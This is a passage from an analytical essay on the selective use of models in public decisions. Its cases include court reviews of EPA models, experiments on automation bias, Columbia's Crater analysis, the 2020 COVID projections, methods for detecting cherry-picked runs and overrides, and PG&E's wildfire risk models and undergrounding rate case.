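In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on science that gave US federal agencies further duties. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *President signs EO to restore gold standard for science*, staff must document how uncertainty carries through their models and be open about how likely their assumptions are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, the White House cites the lobster case as an example of what went wrong. In *Fool's Gold*,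 written for a campaign group, Ellickson (2025) calls the order a bad-faith attack on science.

Agencies can't easily state how likely an assumption is when experts disagree about its probability. The Bureau says its Colorado analysis complies with the order, although it assigned no probabilities to its 400 futures. A switching weight would help here, because an agency could say that it doesn't know how likely assumption A is but that evacuating is better if the chance is above 40%. It could then report whether each expert puts the chance above or below that threshold. The term "overly precautionary" is also meaningless without a threshold. An assumption with a 5% chance of being true may be worth acting on if the precaution imposes little burden and the harm is enormous.

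### How US courts review a contested model

In the United States, people who object to a federal agency's model can challenge a decision based on it in court. Judges ask whether the agency's choice was reasonable and whether the agency explained it. They don't usually decide whether the model is right, and they defer heavily to the agency on technical questions.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won such a case in *Midwest Ozone Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2023). The EPA had to decide which states were sending enough ozone pollution across their borders in 2021 to need emission limits. It estimated 2021 ozone levels by drawing a straight line between measurements from 2016 and a detailed atmospheric model's projections for 2023. In a hypothetical example, a monitor that read 77 parts per billion in 2016 and was projected to read 70 in 2023 would get an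 estimate of 72 for 2021. An industry group called this a shortcut and said the EPA should have modelled 2021 directly.

The court upheld the rule. The straight line started from the kind of model the group preferred, the EPA faced a legal deadline in July 2021, and two other checks had agreed with its result. The group presented data suggesting that the shortcut gave higher ozone figures, but it didn't show that another method would have changed which states the EPA regulated. In effect, the court asked whether the disputed assumption changed the action. To meet that test, a challenger may have to run a rival model, which an association of companies can probably afford but residents behind a levee may not.

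The EPA used a general model of how pollutants spread when it classed MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, as a high-risk air pollutant. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, the model assumed a gas leaving a single 10-metre stack at 20°C. Pure MDI is a solid at that temperature. The text of Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA on Justia shows that the court threw out the classification because the model had no rational relationship to the chemical's physical properties and because the EPA had relied on a minor health effect. An assumption register would have listed "the pollutant is a gas" near the top, and a chemist could have quickly rejected it.

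Courts don't always agree on how much testing a model needs. The Environmental Law Reporter (1986) describes a case about two Ohio power plants beside Lake Erie, in which an appeals court rejected an EPA model because the agency had never compared its predictions with measurements at the plants. Tests at four other sites had given erratic results that depended on local conditions. A different court had accepted EPA models without such tests. When the EPA asked the court in the Ohio case to defer to the agency's expertise, the court reaffirmed its decision. Measurements at the two plants might have shown whether the model worked there.

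## How selective use arises and how to detect it

A decision record or a court case about a decision covers only that decision. An agency could have a reasonable explanation for every forecast it set aside and still have set aside mostly the ones it disliked, and only someone who compared many decisions would notice.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, which leads people to follow the system too often. Researchers have documented this bias well in aviation and healthcare. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice when it fits what a person already believes. Someone who does this may follow the system about as often as they should, but on the wrong occasions.

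### Three experiments on firing a teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both biases in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written review from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score and half that consultants had, and everyone read that it was 95% accurate. Following the score meant firing the teacher with the lowest one, who never had the worst review, so the scores and reviews always conflicted.

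In the second and third experiments, that teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the Moroccan surname El Amrani for others. The table shows the share of participants who followed the score. The comparison of surnames includes only participants of Dutch descent (792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3).

| Study | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
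|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the studies found automation bias. In the first two combined, the odds of following the score were 1.07 times as high when it came from an algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48), so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm, with an odds ratio of 0.54.

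The evidence for selective adherence comes from study 2, where the odds of following the score were 1.5 times as high for the teacher with the Moroccan surname. This result is weak. The p-value was 0.042 on a one-sided test, which the researchers justified by having predicted the direction in advance, and 0.083 on the usual two-sided test. The gap would have disappeared if about 14 of the 383 people who saw the Moroccan surname had chosen differently.

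Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share following the score was 6.2% for the Dutch surname and 12.9% for the Moroccan one. In the algorithm group, the shares were 10.6% and 11.6%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.147), so it doesn't show that algorithms reduce the bias. But study 2 on its own is poor evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

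In study 3, the civil servants were less likely to follow the score against the teacher with the Moroccan surname (odds ratio 0.57). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a scandal explains the reversal. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for checking, with nationality as one of its inputs. Officials had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of fraud. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, a few weeks before the experiment.

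Some evidence supports this explanation. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants (6.9% and 8.8%) could be due to chance. This helps explain why the others distrusted the algorithm, but it does little to explain the surname effect, which appeared with both kinds of advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also consider that civil servants may have wanted to look unprejudiced, since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. Study 3 differed from study 2 in its participants, its date and some details of the task, so nobody can tell from these data which difference mattered.

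All three studies measured whether people followed the score, but not whether they should have. About four in five participants fired the teacher with the worst review, despite reading that the score was 95% accurate. If they believed that figure, many probably ignored the better evidence.

### Judges and risk scores

Real decisions provide some evidence too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which in 2011 made judges consider a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Judges released more people at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

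Green and Chen found a similar pattern in experiments with members of the public, who followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white defendant. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people hardly changed their predictions in response to an algorithm, even when they were told how accurate it was or paid for being right.

The Kentucky result has the advantage of coming from real judges, but two defendants with the same score can differ in ways that the judge can see but that aren't reflected in the score. If those differences are related to race, judges could override low scores more often for black defendants even without being prejudiced. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know whether the overrides were correct, which is difficult because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

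### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency and can disregard or override the output. A score that helps an employer decide whose contract to end would count as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

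Article 14 is aimed at people who follow a system too readily. An official could understand automation bias and override the system freely, but still do so only when she dislikes the result. Making people answer for their decisions might help. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a follow-up experiment designed to test whether it does.

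### Columbia, 2003

Organisations can use a model selectively even if nobody in them is prejudiced. When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used a model called Crater to estimate the damage. Crater was a formula, fitted to impact tests, for how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

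According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, those tests had validated Crater for debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the engineers first estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which suggested that hot gas could reach the aluminium underneath during re-entry.

The engineers discounted this result. They wrote that Crater was "designed to be conservative" and had "overpredicted penetration", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. That fairly described the tests with small debris, but those tests were the wrong evidence because nobody knew whether Crater would overstate or understate the damage from an object 400 times as large. The engineers treated the model as good enough to use on the foam, then adjusted its answer for an error they had measured under other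 conditions.

The caveats also didn't reach mission managers, who heard that the analysis showed no danger of a burn-through but not how far the foam was outside Crater's range. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The sensible response to Crater's alarming result was for NASA to look for other evidence rather than simply believe it, because the model could neither confirm the danger nor rule it out. The result was about tiles, whereas the board found that the foam had critically damaged the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. The board also judged Crater inadequate for assessing this kind of damage, in a finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Staff made three requests for images of the wing in orbit, and the board counted at least eight further missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now's account of its report.

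### COVID-19 projections, 2020

In late March 2020, the White House projected that COVID-19 would kill between 100,000 and 240,000 Americans even with strict social distancing. NPR's *5 Key Facts The White House Isn’t Saying About Their COVID-19 Projections* notes that officials gave few details of their own calculations. They pointed instead to a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington that had similar results.

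By early April, IHME's projection had fallen to about 60,000 deaths. On 10 April President Trump mentioned that figure and said the country seemed to be heading for a total "substantially below the 100,000" (Trump (2020), *Remarks at a White House Coronavirus Task Force Press Briefing*). He left out the condition, stated in a heading on IHME's website, that full social distancing would last through May. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder (2021)) explains that this meant stay-at-home orders, closed schools and businesses, and severe limits on travel. The model assumed that every state without these measures would adopt them within a week and keep them until 30 May. Much of the country never had such a lockdown, and by the end of May 107,000 people had died.

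Schroeder argues that IHME had made a *conditional projection*, an estimate of what would happen if a certain policy were in place, and that the public mistook it for a forecast. A governor deciding whether to close schools needs two conditional projections, one with the schools closed and one with them open. A forecast doesn't help, because it already includes a guess about what the governor will do. IHME had projected only the strict policy, so Schroeder says the White House misused the model by citing it to support a short extension of much weaker measures. He also thinks IHME was partly to blame for the confusion, because its director had spoken of making "a forecast".

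Another warning came by mid-April. The University of Sydney's *US COVID-19 deaths poorly predicted by IHME model* (2020) reported that actual death rates in 70% of states fell outside the model's 95% prediction intervals. If the intervals had been accurate, only about 5% of states would have.

In early May the projections got worse. The New York Times published a leaked government document projecting that daily deaths would rise from about 1,800 to 3,000 by 1 June, and IHME more than doubled its April figure, to about 134,000 deaths by early August. The White House first replied that the leaked document had not been shown to its coronavirus task force or "gone through interagency vetting" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2020). The next day the press secretary said that it assumed "zero mitigation". Justin Lessler, the epidemiologist who had made the projections, told NPR that they did assume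 some mitigation (*Fact Check*, 2020). In some of his scenarios, for example, existing measures continued at half their earlier effectiveness. The President made the same complaint about the IHME figure, and IHME replied that its model "includes mitigation and always has" (Sherman, 2020, *Trump wrong that COVID-19 death projections omit revisions based on social distancing*).

The White House also published a chart of its own. The Council of Economic Advisers had drawn a "cubic fit" through the daily deaths, a curve of the form

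$$y=a+bt+ct^2+dt^3,$$

where $t$ is the date. Such a curve can smooth out irregular data, but it contains nothing about how a disease spreads, and beyond the last data point it can soon shoot up or plunge. This one reached zero deaths by the middle of May, according to Mediaite's *Ten Days Ago, White House Economic Team Projected Pandemic Deaths Would Fall* (2020). Vice pointed out that the chart also included older, lower IHME projections, which made the curve look more reasonable than it would have beside the latest one alone.

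Officials had answers to much of this. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, said their projection had always been 100,000 to 240,000 deaths, and the President had returned to about 100,000 by early May. In April he had attributed the lower figure to distancing, which he thought at least 90% of people were practising. The complaint about the leak had some merit, since Lessler had run only about a third of his scenarios and said he didn't know whether 3,000 deaths a day was likely.

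Kevin Hassett, the economic adviser behind the chart, defended it in an interview for CNN's *Dramatic Shift, Models Project More Deaths As States Reopen* (2020). He said the curve was only a way to see how well IHME's forecasts matched the data, and that nobody had used it to make decisions. The Washington Post had reported that the administration used it partly to justify reopening the economy, but Hassett said the President's chief of staff had never seen anyone show it to the President for that purpose. His explanation makes sense for the part of the curve that covered past deaths, but it doesn't explain why the curve continued into the future.

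### Five forms of selective use

Several habits appear in both cases, and the table adds two that are easy to miss. Each habit can also have an honest explanation. The flood examples are invented.

| Form | Example | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among models | An agency cites whichever of two flood models gives the lower risk. | The chosen model has a better record on that kind of flood. |
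| Choosing among runs | It runs one model with ten settings and reports the lowest result. | It chose those settings before the runs. |
| Moving the threshold | It raises its evacuation level from 6 to 6.5 metres after seeing a forecast of 6.3. | It has just learned that the new flood wall can hold 6.5 metres. |
| Scrutinising only unwelcome results | It rechecks every alarm and no "safe" forecast. | Alarms are wrong much more often. |
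| Dropping caveats as a result moves upward | "2%, or 7.5% if the critics are right" becomes "2%", and then "low risk". | The caveat couldn't change the decision. |

Honest people can still bias the overall picture by checking only unwelcome results. Suppose a model produces 100 alarms and 100 "safe" outputs, and data errors have reversed ten of each. A careful team rechecks all the alarms and finds the ten false ones. Every correction is right, but the agency now has 90 alarms and 110 "safe" outputs, ten of which are dangerous, so the overall risk looks too low. Before the checks, the individual results were less accurate, but the number of alarms was correct because the two sets of errors cancelled out.

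An agency can prevent much selective use by committing to a model, settings and threshold in advance. If it hasn't done so, or a reviewer doubts that it kept to its plan, three tests can help.

### Comparing the runs made with the runs cited

A reviewer can start by asking for a log of every run and comparing it with the results that reached decision-makers. Suppose an agency runs a flood model with ten different settings before each of eight briefings and cites one result each time. If it chose without regard to the results, the cited figure would be in the lower half about four times out of eight. The chance that it would be there all eight times is

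$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^8=\tfrac{1}{256}.$$

The reviewer should then check which settings produced those figures. If the agency used the same settings for all eight briefings, it may have a standard version of the model that gives low results. That version could be wrong, but the agency didn't choose new settings for each briefing to get a low figure. If the settings changed between briefings and the result was always low, the agency needs a very good explanation.

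The log has to include unfinished and abandoned runs, because someone who dislikes the early results can stop a run before it produces a final figure. It also has to show how complete the set of runs was. Lessler's leaked graphs came from his own runs, but a reader who saw only the graphs couldn't have known that two-thirds of the scenarios were missing. People who want to cause alarm can also use partial results.

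A log misses any runs that staff make outside the official system. An analyst could try prompts for a language model on a personal account, then enter only the one with the most favorable result in the official system. The reviewer can partly check for this by rerunning the cited configuration alongside several close variants. If small changes to the prompt nearly always raise the estimated risk, someone may have searched for a version that kept the estimate low.

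### Asking whether the objection works both ways

The next test is to ask whether the same people would have raised the same objection to the opposite result. In May 2020 the White House complained that the higher projections wrongly assumed no mitigation. A month earlier, the President had cited a projection of 60,000 deaths without mentioning that it assumed far more mitigation than most states were willing to impose. Anyone checking the projections' mitigation assumptions should have objected to the 60,000 figure first.

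Columbia is a harder case because the engineers' objection, that Crater exaggerated damage, applied only to alarming results. They would hardly have raised it if Crater had predicted a shallow scratch, but that alone doesn't make it unfair. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner can reasonably doubt its alarms without doubting its silence. A one-sided objection is fair if the model is known to err in that direction under conditions like the present ones. The engineers' objection failed this test because Crater was not known to exaggerate damage under conditions like Columbia's. They did have another objection, that the foam was much too large for the model, which would have counted just as much against a reassuring result.

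To check whether people object to a flaw only when they dislike the result, a reviewer can look through earlier reports for welcome results with the same flaw and see whether anyone complained. An agency can also run a small experiment in which half of its reviewers get a report where the model predicts a flood, and the other half get the same report with the opposite prediction. It then compares their comments on the method. If the first group mentions the short flow record three times as often, that suggests the prediction affects how reviewers judge the method. The agency should tell the reviewers about the experiment afterwards and make sure that neither version is filed as a real forecast.

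### Comparing overrides by direction

The third test uses what happened after each decision. In an invented example, an agency receives 100 "safe" outputs and 100 alarms from a flood model. It overrides 5 of the "safe" outputs and 40 of the alarms.

The gap alone does not prove selective use. Suppose 25 of the 100 alarms are true and all but one of the "safe" outputs are right. An official with perfect knowledge would override 75 alarms and one "safe" output, which is an even larger gap. If the agency punished officials for the gap, they could close it by overriding a few "safe" outputs at random, which would make their decisions worse.

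A more useful question is whether the alarms officials overrode were less likely to be true than those they followed. Here are three ways the 25 true alarms could have been divided between the two groups.

| Followed alarms that were true | Overridden alarms that were true | What the overrides added |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 60 (40%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | Officials were good at spotting false alarms. |
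| 15 of 60 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | Nothing. They could have drawn lots. |
| 9 of 60 (15%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | Less than nothing. They tended to dismiss the real floods. |

In the middle row, officials had no useful information beyond the model, so they had no reason to treat some alarms differently from others. Whether they should have followed all of them depends on the costs. If acting on an alarm costs $1 million and avoids a $10 million loss when the alarm is true, acting is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being true. Each of the 100 alarms had a 25% chance, so the agency should have acted on all of them. Overriding 40 saved $40 million but led to $100 million in avoidable losses. If acting cost $3 million, the threshold would be 30%, and the agency should have ignored all 100. Following 60 and ignoring 40 makes sense only if the agency faces some other limit,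 such as having only enough crews for 60.

Forty overrides are too few for a firm conclusion. If 10 of 40 were true, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, so the officials might have had some skill or done worse than chance. The reviewer can learn almost nothing from the five overridden "safe" outputs. She will usually need to combine data from several seasons, or from several agencies that use the same model.

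Acting on an alarm can also hide whether it was true. Suppose that whenever officials follow an alarm, they open a gate that diverts some of the water. Of the 60 alarms they follow, 24 are true, but the gate prevents nine of the floods. The records then show 15 floods after 60 followed alarms and 10 floods after 40 overridden ones, or 25% for both. The officials appear to have no skill, although 40% of the alarms they followed were true, compared with 25% of those they overrode. The child-welfare agency's records had the same problem. The flood agency can avoid it by measuring something that the gate doesn't affect, such as the flow of water upstream.

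Sometimes the error goes the other way, and overrides look more accurate than they were. If an agency inspects a levee for cracks only where it follows an alarm, it will miss most of the cracks at sites where it overrode one. Ten of 40 overridden alarms might be real, but if only one of those cracks causes a visible leak that year, the overrides will seem to have been right 39 times out of 40. To check, the agency could send an inspector to a random 20 of the 40 sites. If ten of the 40 have cracks, she should find about five, which the agency can then repair.

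## A full case: wildfire risk models in California

Power lines can start wildfires, and California's utilities use risk models to decide which lines to bury or insulate and which to switch off in dangerous weather. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies electricity to much of northern and central California. One of its lines started the 2018 Camp Fire, which devastated the town of Paradise and caused losses of about $20 billion. PG&E's customers pay for most of its safety work, so residents' groups, consumer advocates and regulators challenge its models in public filings. Outsiders can therefore follow the dispute from the models' assumptions to the money spent.

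### How the model puts a number on a power line

PG&E's Wildfire Distribution Risk Model covers the local lines that bring power to homes and businesses. For each stretch of line, PG&E multiplies the chance that it starts a fire by the harm such a fire would do:

$$\text{risk}=P(\text{ignition})\times\text{consequence}.$$

In an invented example, a power line has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a fire this year, and the fire would do $500 million of damage. The risk is then $500,000 a year.

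PG&E estimates the chance of ignition with statistical models fitted to records of past faults and fires. This is the part of its risk model learned from data, and it assumes that lines will keep failing for much the same reasons as before.

PG&E estimates the consequence partly by simulation, as the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026) describes. It picked 571 of the worst fire-weather days between 2003 and 2022 and simulates how fires would spread in that weather. It uses each fire's speed and flame length to help judge whether the fire would be destructive. It also considers whether the line is in a high-risk area and whether the day was dry and windy, then assigns a consequence to each combination.

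PG&E makes value judgements when it converts deaths, burnt homes and power cuts into dollars. It makes another when it decides whether one fire that does $10 billion of damage is worse than a hundred fires that do $100 million each.

### Weather the models have not seen

In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures around Los Angeles. In March the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety), the state agency that reviews utilities' wildfire plans, asked the advisory board whether utilities' risk models allowed for conditions like those in the fires. The board, which consists of seven experts appointed by the governor and the legislature, looked at Southern California Edison, San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) and PG&E, although the fires were outside PG&E's territory. Its staff completed a final draft in May 2026. The draft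 covers only the consequence half of the calculation, so it doesn't test how well the utilities predict ignitions.

All three utilities take the weather for their planning models from selected past days. The advantage is that the wind, heat and dryness of a past day did occur together. But modellers can't make only the wind stronger, and they leave out combinations that haven't happened yet. SDG&E's 125 days come from only nine years, 2013 to 2021. Edison's records run from 1980 to 2021, and it uses between 29 and 464 days, depending on the climate zone. Neither period includes January 2025. The Ahr valley's flood map had a similar gap, but the event it left out had already happened.

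Utilities mostly use fire-spread models based on the Rothermel equations, which researchers developed from laboratory fires in winds below 12 mph. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board says 12 mph in the laboratory corresponds to about 30 mph in the field, but gusts in January 2025 reached 70–80 mph, with isolated gusts near 100. At high wind speeds, simulated fires can become unrealistically long and thin. The equations also leave out embers, which strong winds carry far ahead of a fire. Modellers can add a separate calculation for embers, but its designers intended it for flat or regularly rolling land, not canyons.

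Technosylva, which supplies fire-simulation software, objected to an earlier draft. It said it had evaluated more than 5,000 fires and that its models simulated wind-driven fires particularly well. The board replied that the study Technosylva cited had counted any wind above 18.6 mph as high. Good results in that category are weak evidence of how well the models simulate a fire in 70 mph gusts.

Technosylva also cited a proposal to accept a 35% error in a fire's speed as a reasonable standard. The board accepted that this might be good enough during a fire, when experts can correct the forecast, but not for planning, where the damage depends on the area burnt. The board's view is supported by the fact that an error in speed produces a larger error in area. If a fire keeps the same shape, its area grows with the square of the distance it travels, so a speed 35% too high gives $1.35^2\approx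 1.82$ times the true area, and a speed 35% too low gives $0.65^2\approx 0.42$ times. The damage also depends on where the homes are, and PG&E reported a "poor correlation" between simulated fires and the structures that real fires destroyed.

PG&E combines the simulations with other evidence, so it may depend on them less than the other two utilities do. The board suggests checking this with an ablation of the kind described earlier, comparing PG&E's current method with one that uses only its fire potential index, a general measure of fire danger. If removing the simulated speed and flame length hardly changed the results, the dispute over laboratory winds would matter little for PG&E's plans.

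### Ranking lines and pricing their risk

The board made no recommendations for the models that utilities use to decide whether to cut off power the next day. Those models use current forecasts, and staff also consult meteorologists, fire experts and field crews. Once the danger exceeds the shutoff threshold, the size of the excess may not matter.

For long-term plans, utilities use risk figures to decide which lines to work on first and to compare a line's absolute risk with the cost of reducing it. A model can be good enough for ranking lines but not for the comparison with cost. If it underestimates every line's risk by half, the ranking is still correct, but a project whose benefits are really 1.6 times its cost will appear to return only 0.8 times its cost, and the utility may reject it.

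More extreme weather could also change the ranking if some lines would do far more damage than others on the worst days. The effect depends on whether the utility ranks lines by *expected value*, the probability-weighted average of all outcomes, or by a *tail value*, which summarises the worst outcomes. Here are two invented lines, each simulated on ten equally likely days.

| Line | Damage from a fire | Average | Worst day |
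|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million on all ten days | $100 million | $100 million |
| B | $20 million on nine days, $500 million on the tenth | $68 million | $500 million |

A utility would work on line A first if it ranked lines by the average, but on line B first if it ranked them by the worst day. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets utility rates, requires utilities to use expected values in cost-benefit calculations but lets them analyze tail values as well. PG&E and SDG&E have reported averages, while Edison has used the worst of its selected days.

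SDG&E told the board that adding more extreme scenarios would probably change its averages very little. That depends on how extreme the scenarios are. Suppose fires on its 125 days do an average of $200 million in damage, and SDG&E adds one more day with equal weight. If a fire on that day does $1 billion in damage, the average rises by 3%. If it does $20 billion, like the Camp Fire, the average rises by 79%.

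The board made four recommendations to Energy Safety:

1. Fully implement the board's recommendations of 2025, which dealt largely with how utilities measure and report uncertainty.
2. Be cautious about basing decisions on absolute values of modelled risk.
3. Require utilities to compare the rankings they get from expected values with those from maximum or tail values.
4. Require utilities to test alternatives or supplements to fire-spread models, including under realistic extremes, and report the results.

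Comparing the rankings should take little work, because the utilities already have simulated results for each day. If the two rankings are nearly the same, a utility can start work on the top-ranked lines while the argument about averages continues. But both rankings would come from the same past days and equations, so agreement between them wouldn't show that the order would hold in a storm like that of January 2025. Showing that would also require following the fourth recommendation.

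### The request to bury 2,000 miles

PG&E's 2023 rate case shows how much such figures mattered in a decision worth billions of dollars. PG&E can bury a line or replace its bare wire with plastic-coated wire, called *covered conductor*. The CPUC's *Decision on Test Year 2023 General Rate Case* (2023) records how PG&E's request for 2023 to 2026 changed. The table gives rounded figures, and some of those for burial include about 100 miles of rebuilding around Paradise.

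| Plan | Miles to bury | Cost | Miles to cover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E, June 2021 | About 200 | $0.9 billion | 1,638 | $2.5 billion |
| PG&E, February 2022 | About 3,400 | $10.0 billion | 320 | $0.5 billion |
| PG&E, December 2022 | 2,000 | $5.9 billion | 320 | $0.5 billion |
| Approved, November 2023 | 1,230 | $3.7 billion | 778 | $1.0 billion |

PG&E made the last change in its reply brief, after the hearings, and the other parties had about six weeks to respond. PG&E also hadn't included the larger burial plans in the risk review that utilities go through before a rate case. It had forecast only about 440 miles of burial in that review. The CPUC acknowledged that these changes might have hindered the other parties' work.

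PG&E argued that burying a line cuts its risk of starting a fire by 99%, compared with 62% for covering it. Nobody in the case disputed the 99%, and the CPUC didn't test it. But the CPUC did note Energy Safety's objection that PG&E's figure ignored the smaller wires that connect the main line to buildings. Those wires caused about 12% of the reportable ignitions in high-threat areas from 2019 to 2022. If that share applied to a stretch where PG&E buried the main line and left the smaller wires overhead, burial would prevent only about

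$$0.88\times 0.99\approx 87\%$$

of ignitions. The figure for covered conductor was uncertain too. A later study by the utilities put its effectiveness between about 60% and 90%.

The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, proposed covering 1,800 miles of power lines and burying 200. PG&E calculated that from 2024 to 2026 its own plan would remove up to 20% of the wildfire risk in high-threat areas and TURN's would remove 18%. TURN estimated that its plan would cost $1.6 billion over those years. PG&E's would have cost about $5.2 billion, or about $3.6 billion more to remove up to two more percentage points of the risk.

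The two plans came surprisingly close. If every mile carried the same risk, TURN's plan would have reduced risk only about 56% as much as PG&E's, because it covered most lines instead of burying them. A likely reason is that TURN chose riskier lines. PG&E had sorted its lines into 25 groups by risk and proposed work in all of them, whereas TURN wanted to concentrate burial on the riskiest circuits. TURN also counted on other safety measures, which may explain part of the result, but the choice of lines may have mattered as much as whether to bury or cover them. If so, the model's ranking was more useful to the decision than its estimate of total risk.

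One draft decision would have allowed burying 200 miles of power lines, the same as TURN's plan, and a second would have allowed 973. On 16 November 2023 the commissioners unanimously approved a final version of the second, which raised the total to 1,230 miles and included 778 miles of covered conductor, according to the CPUC (2023).

### How much the model counted

PG&E had also calculated how much risk each method would remove per dollar, and projected scores of 5.9 for burial and 5.6 for covering by 2026. It told the CPUC that these scores were "not a significant driver" of its choice because they were similar, and the CPUC agreed that the evidence supported this.

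Uncertainty about the size of fires mattered little to this part of the dispute, because burying a line and covering it each prevent a share of the same damage. If the model understates that damage by half, both scores are half what they should be, and the same method still scores higher. That ranking depends on the cost of each method and the share of ignitions it prevents. Uncertainty about fire size matters more when the CPUC has to decide whether either method is worth the money.

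The decision therefore depended mostly on cost and on whether PG&E could finish the work. PG&E had buried 73 miles in 2021 and 180 in 2022, and planned to bury 750 in 2026. Lines awaiting burial still have bare wire, which the CPUC called the highest-risk scenario. The CPUC also considered a cheaper technology that limits the current when a wire touches the ground, and the effect on telephone and internet companies that use PG&E's poles.

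The CPUC concluded that the approved mix would reduce more risk than PG&E's plan, at a lower cost. But if every mile were equally risky, the mix would reduce about 22% less risk than the plan, based on PG&E's own percentages. The CPUC's conclusion must therefore depend on something else, such as which lines PG&E treats, how soon it finishes, or what other measures protect the covered lines. That assumption is worth checking against what PG&E has built, and the progress reports the CPUC required should make this easier.

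### Giving catastrophes extra weight

In February 2026 the three utilities asked the CPUC to approve rules for judging ten-year burial programmes under a state law, Senate Bill 884. The utilities would calculate a benefit-cost ratio for each project, which would be above 1 if the benefits exceed the costs. Part of the dispute is about *risk scaling*, which counts a dollar of catastrophic loss as more than a dollar. Burial prevents some catastrophic fires, so scaling raises its ratio.

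The CPUC has allowed utilities to use scaling, but since August 2025 it has required those that combine scaling with a statistical model of extreme losses to report unscaled results too. The utilities accept this requirement but want to be able to choose projects by either the scaled or the unscaled ratio. The scaled ratio is never lower, so a utility that could choose between them for each project could approve any project that passes with scaling, even if it fails without it.

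The Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026), a residents' group from Ramona, near San Diego, calls the utilities' scaling "self-serving". It points out that utilities earn a return on money they invest. PG&E's return was about 10.25% of shareholders' equity in 2025. This return gives PG&E a reason to prefer burying power lines, but it doesn't show the scaling is wrong.

PG&E counts each dollar of loss above $1 billion as $7.50. It took this factor from a *catastrophe bond* issued on its behalf in August 2018. Investors in such a bond lose money if a disaster happens, and the return they demand is a multiple of the loss they expect. The multiples on similar deals ranged from 5.4 to 23. PG&E uses a separate factor for losses between $100 million and $1 billion, which the following example leaves out for simplicity. With everything below $1 billion counted at face value, a $10 billion fire counts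 as

$$1+7.5\times(10-1)=68.5\text{ billion dollars}.$$

Suppose that over its lifetime a ten-mile line has a 20% chance of causing a $50 million fire and a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion one. Each adds $10 million to the expected loss, for a total of $20 million. With scaling, the total is

$$0.2\times 50+0.001\times 68{,}500=78.5\text{ million dollars}.$$

At the average costs approved in 2023, burying the line costs about $30 million and covering it costs about $13.5 million. Suppose burial prevents all the expected loss and covering prevents 62% of it. The table excludes savings on maintenance and power cuts.

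| Choice | Cost | Benefit, unscaled | Ratio | Benefit, scaled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bury | $30 million | $20 million | 0.67 | $78.5 million | 2.6 |
| Cover | $13.5 million | $12.4 million | 0.92 | $48.7 million | 3.6 |
| Bury instead of covering | $16.5 million more | $7.6 million more | 0.46 | $29.8 million more | 1.8 |

Each project is worth its cost only with scaling. Covering has the higher ratio with or without it, but for a utility that could do either project, the relevant row is the last one, which shows that the extra protection from burial is worth the extra money only with scaling.

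As in the levee example, the better action changes at a threshold. Burial is better than covering only if each dollar above $1 billion counts as at least $3.60.

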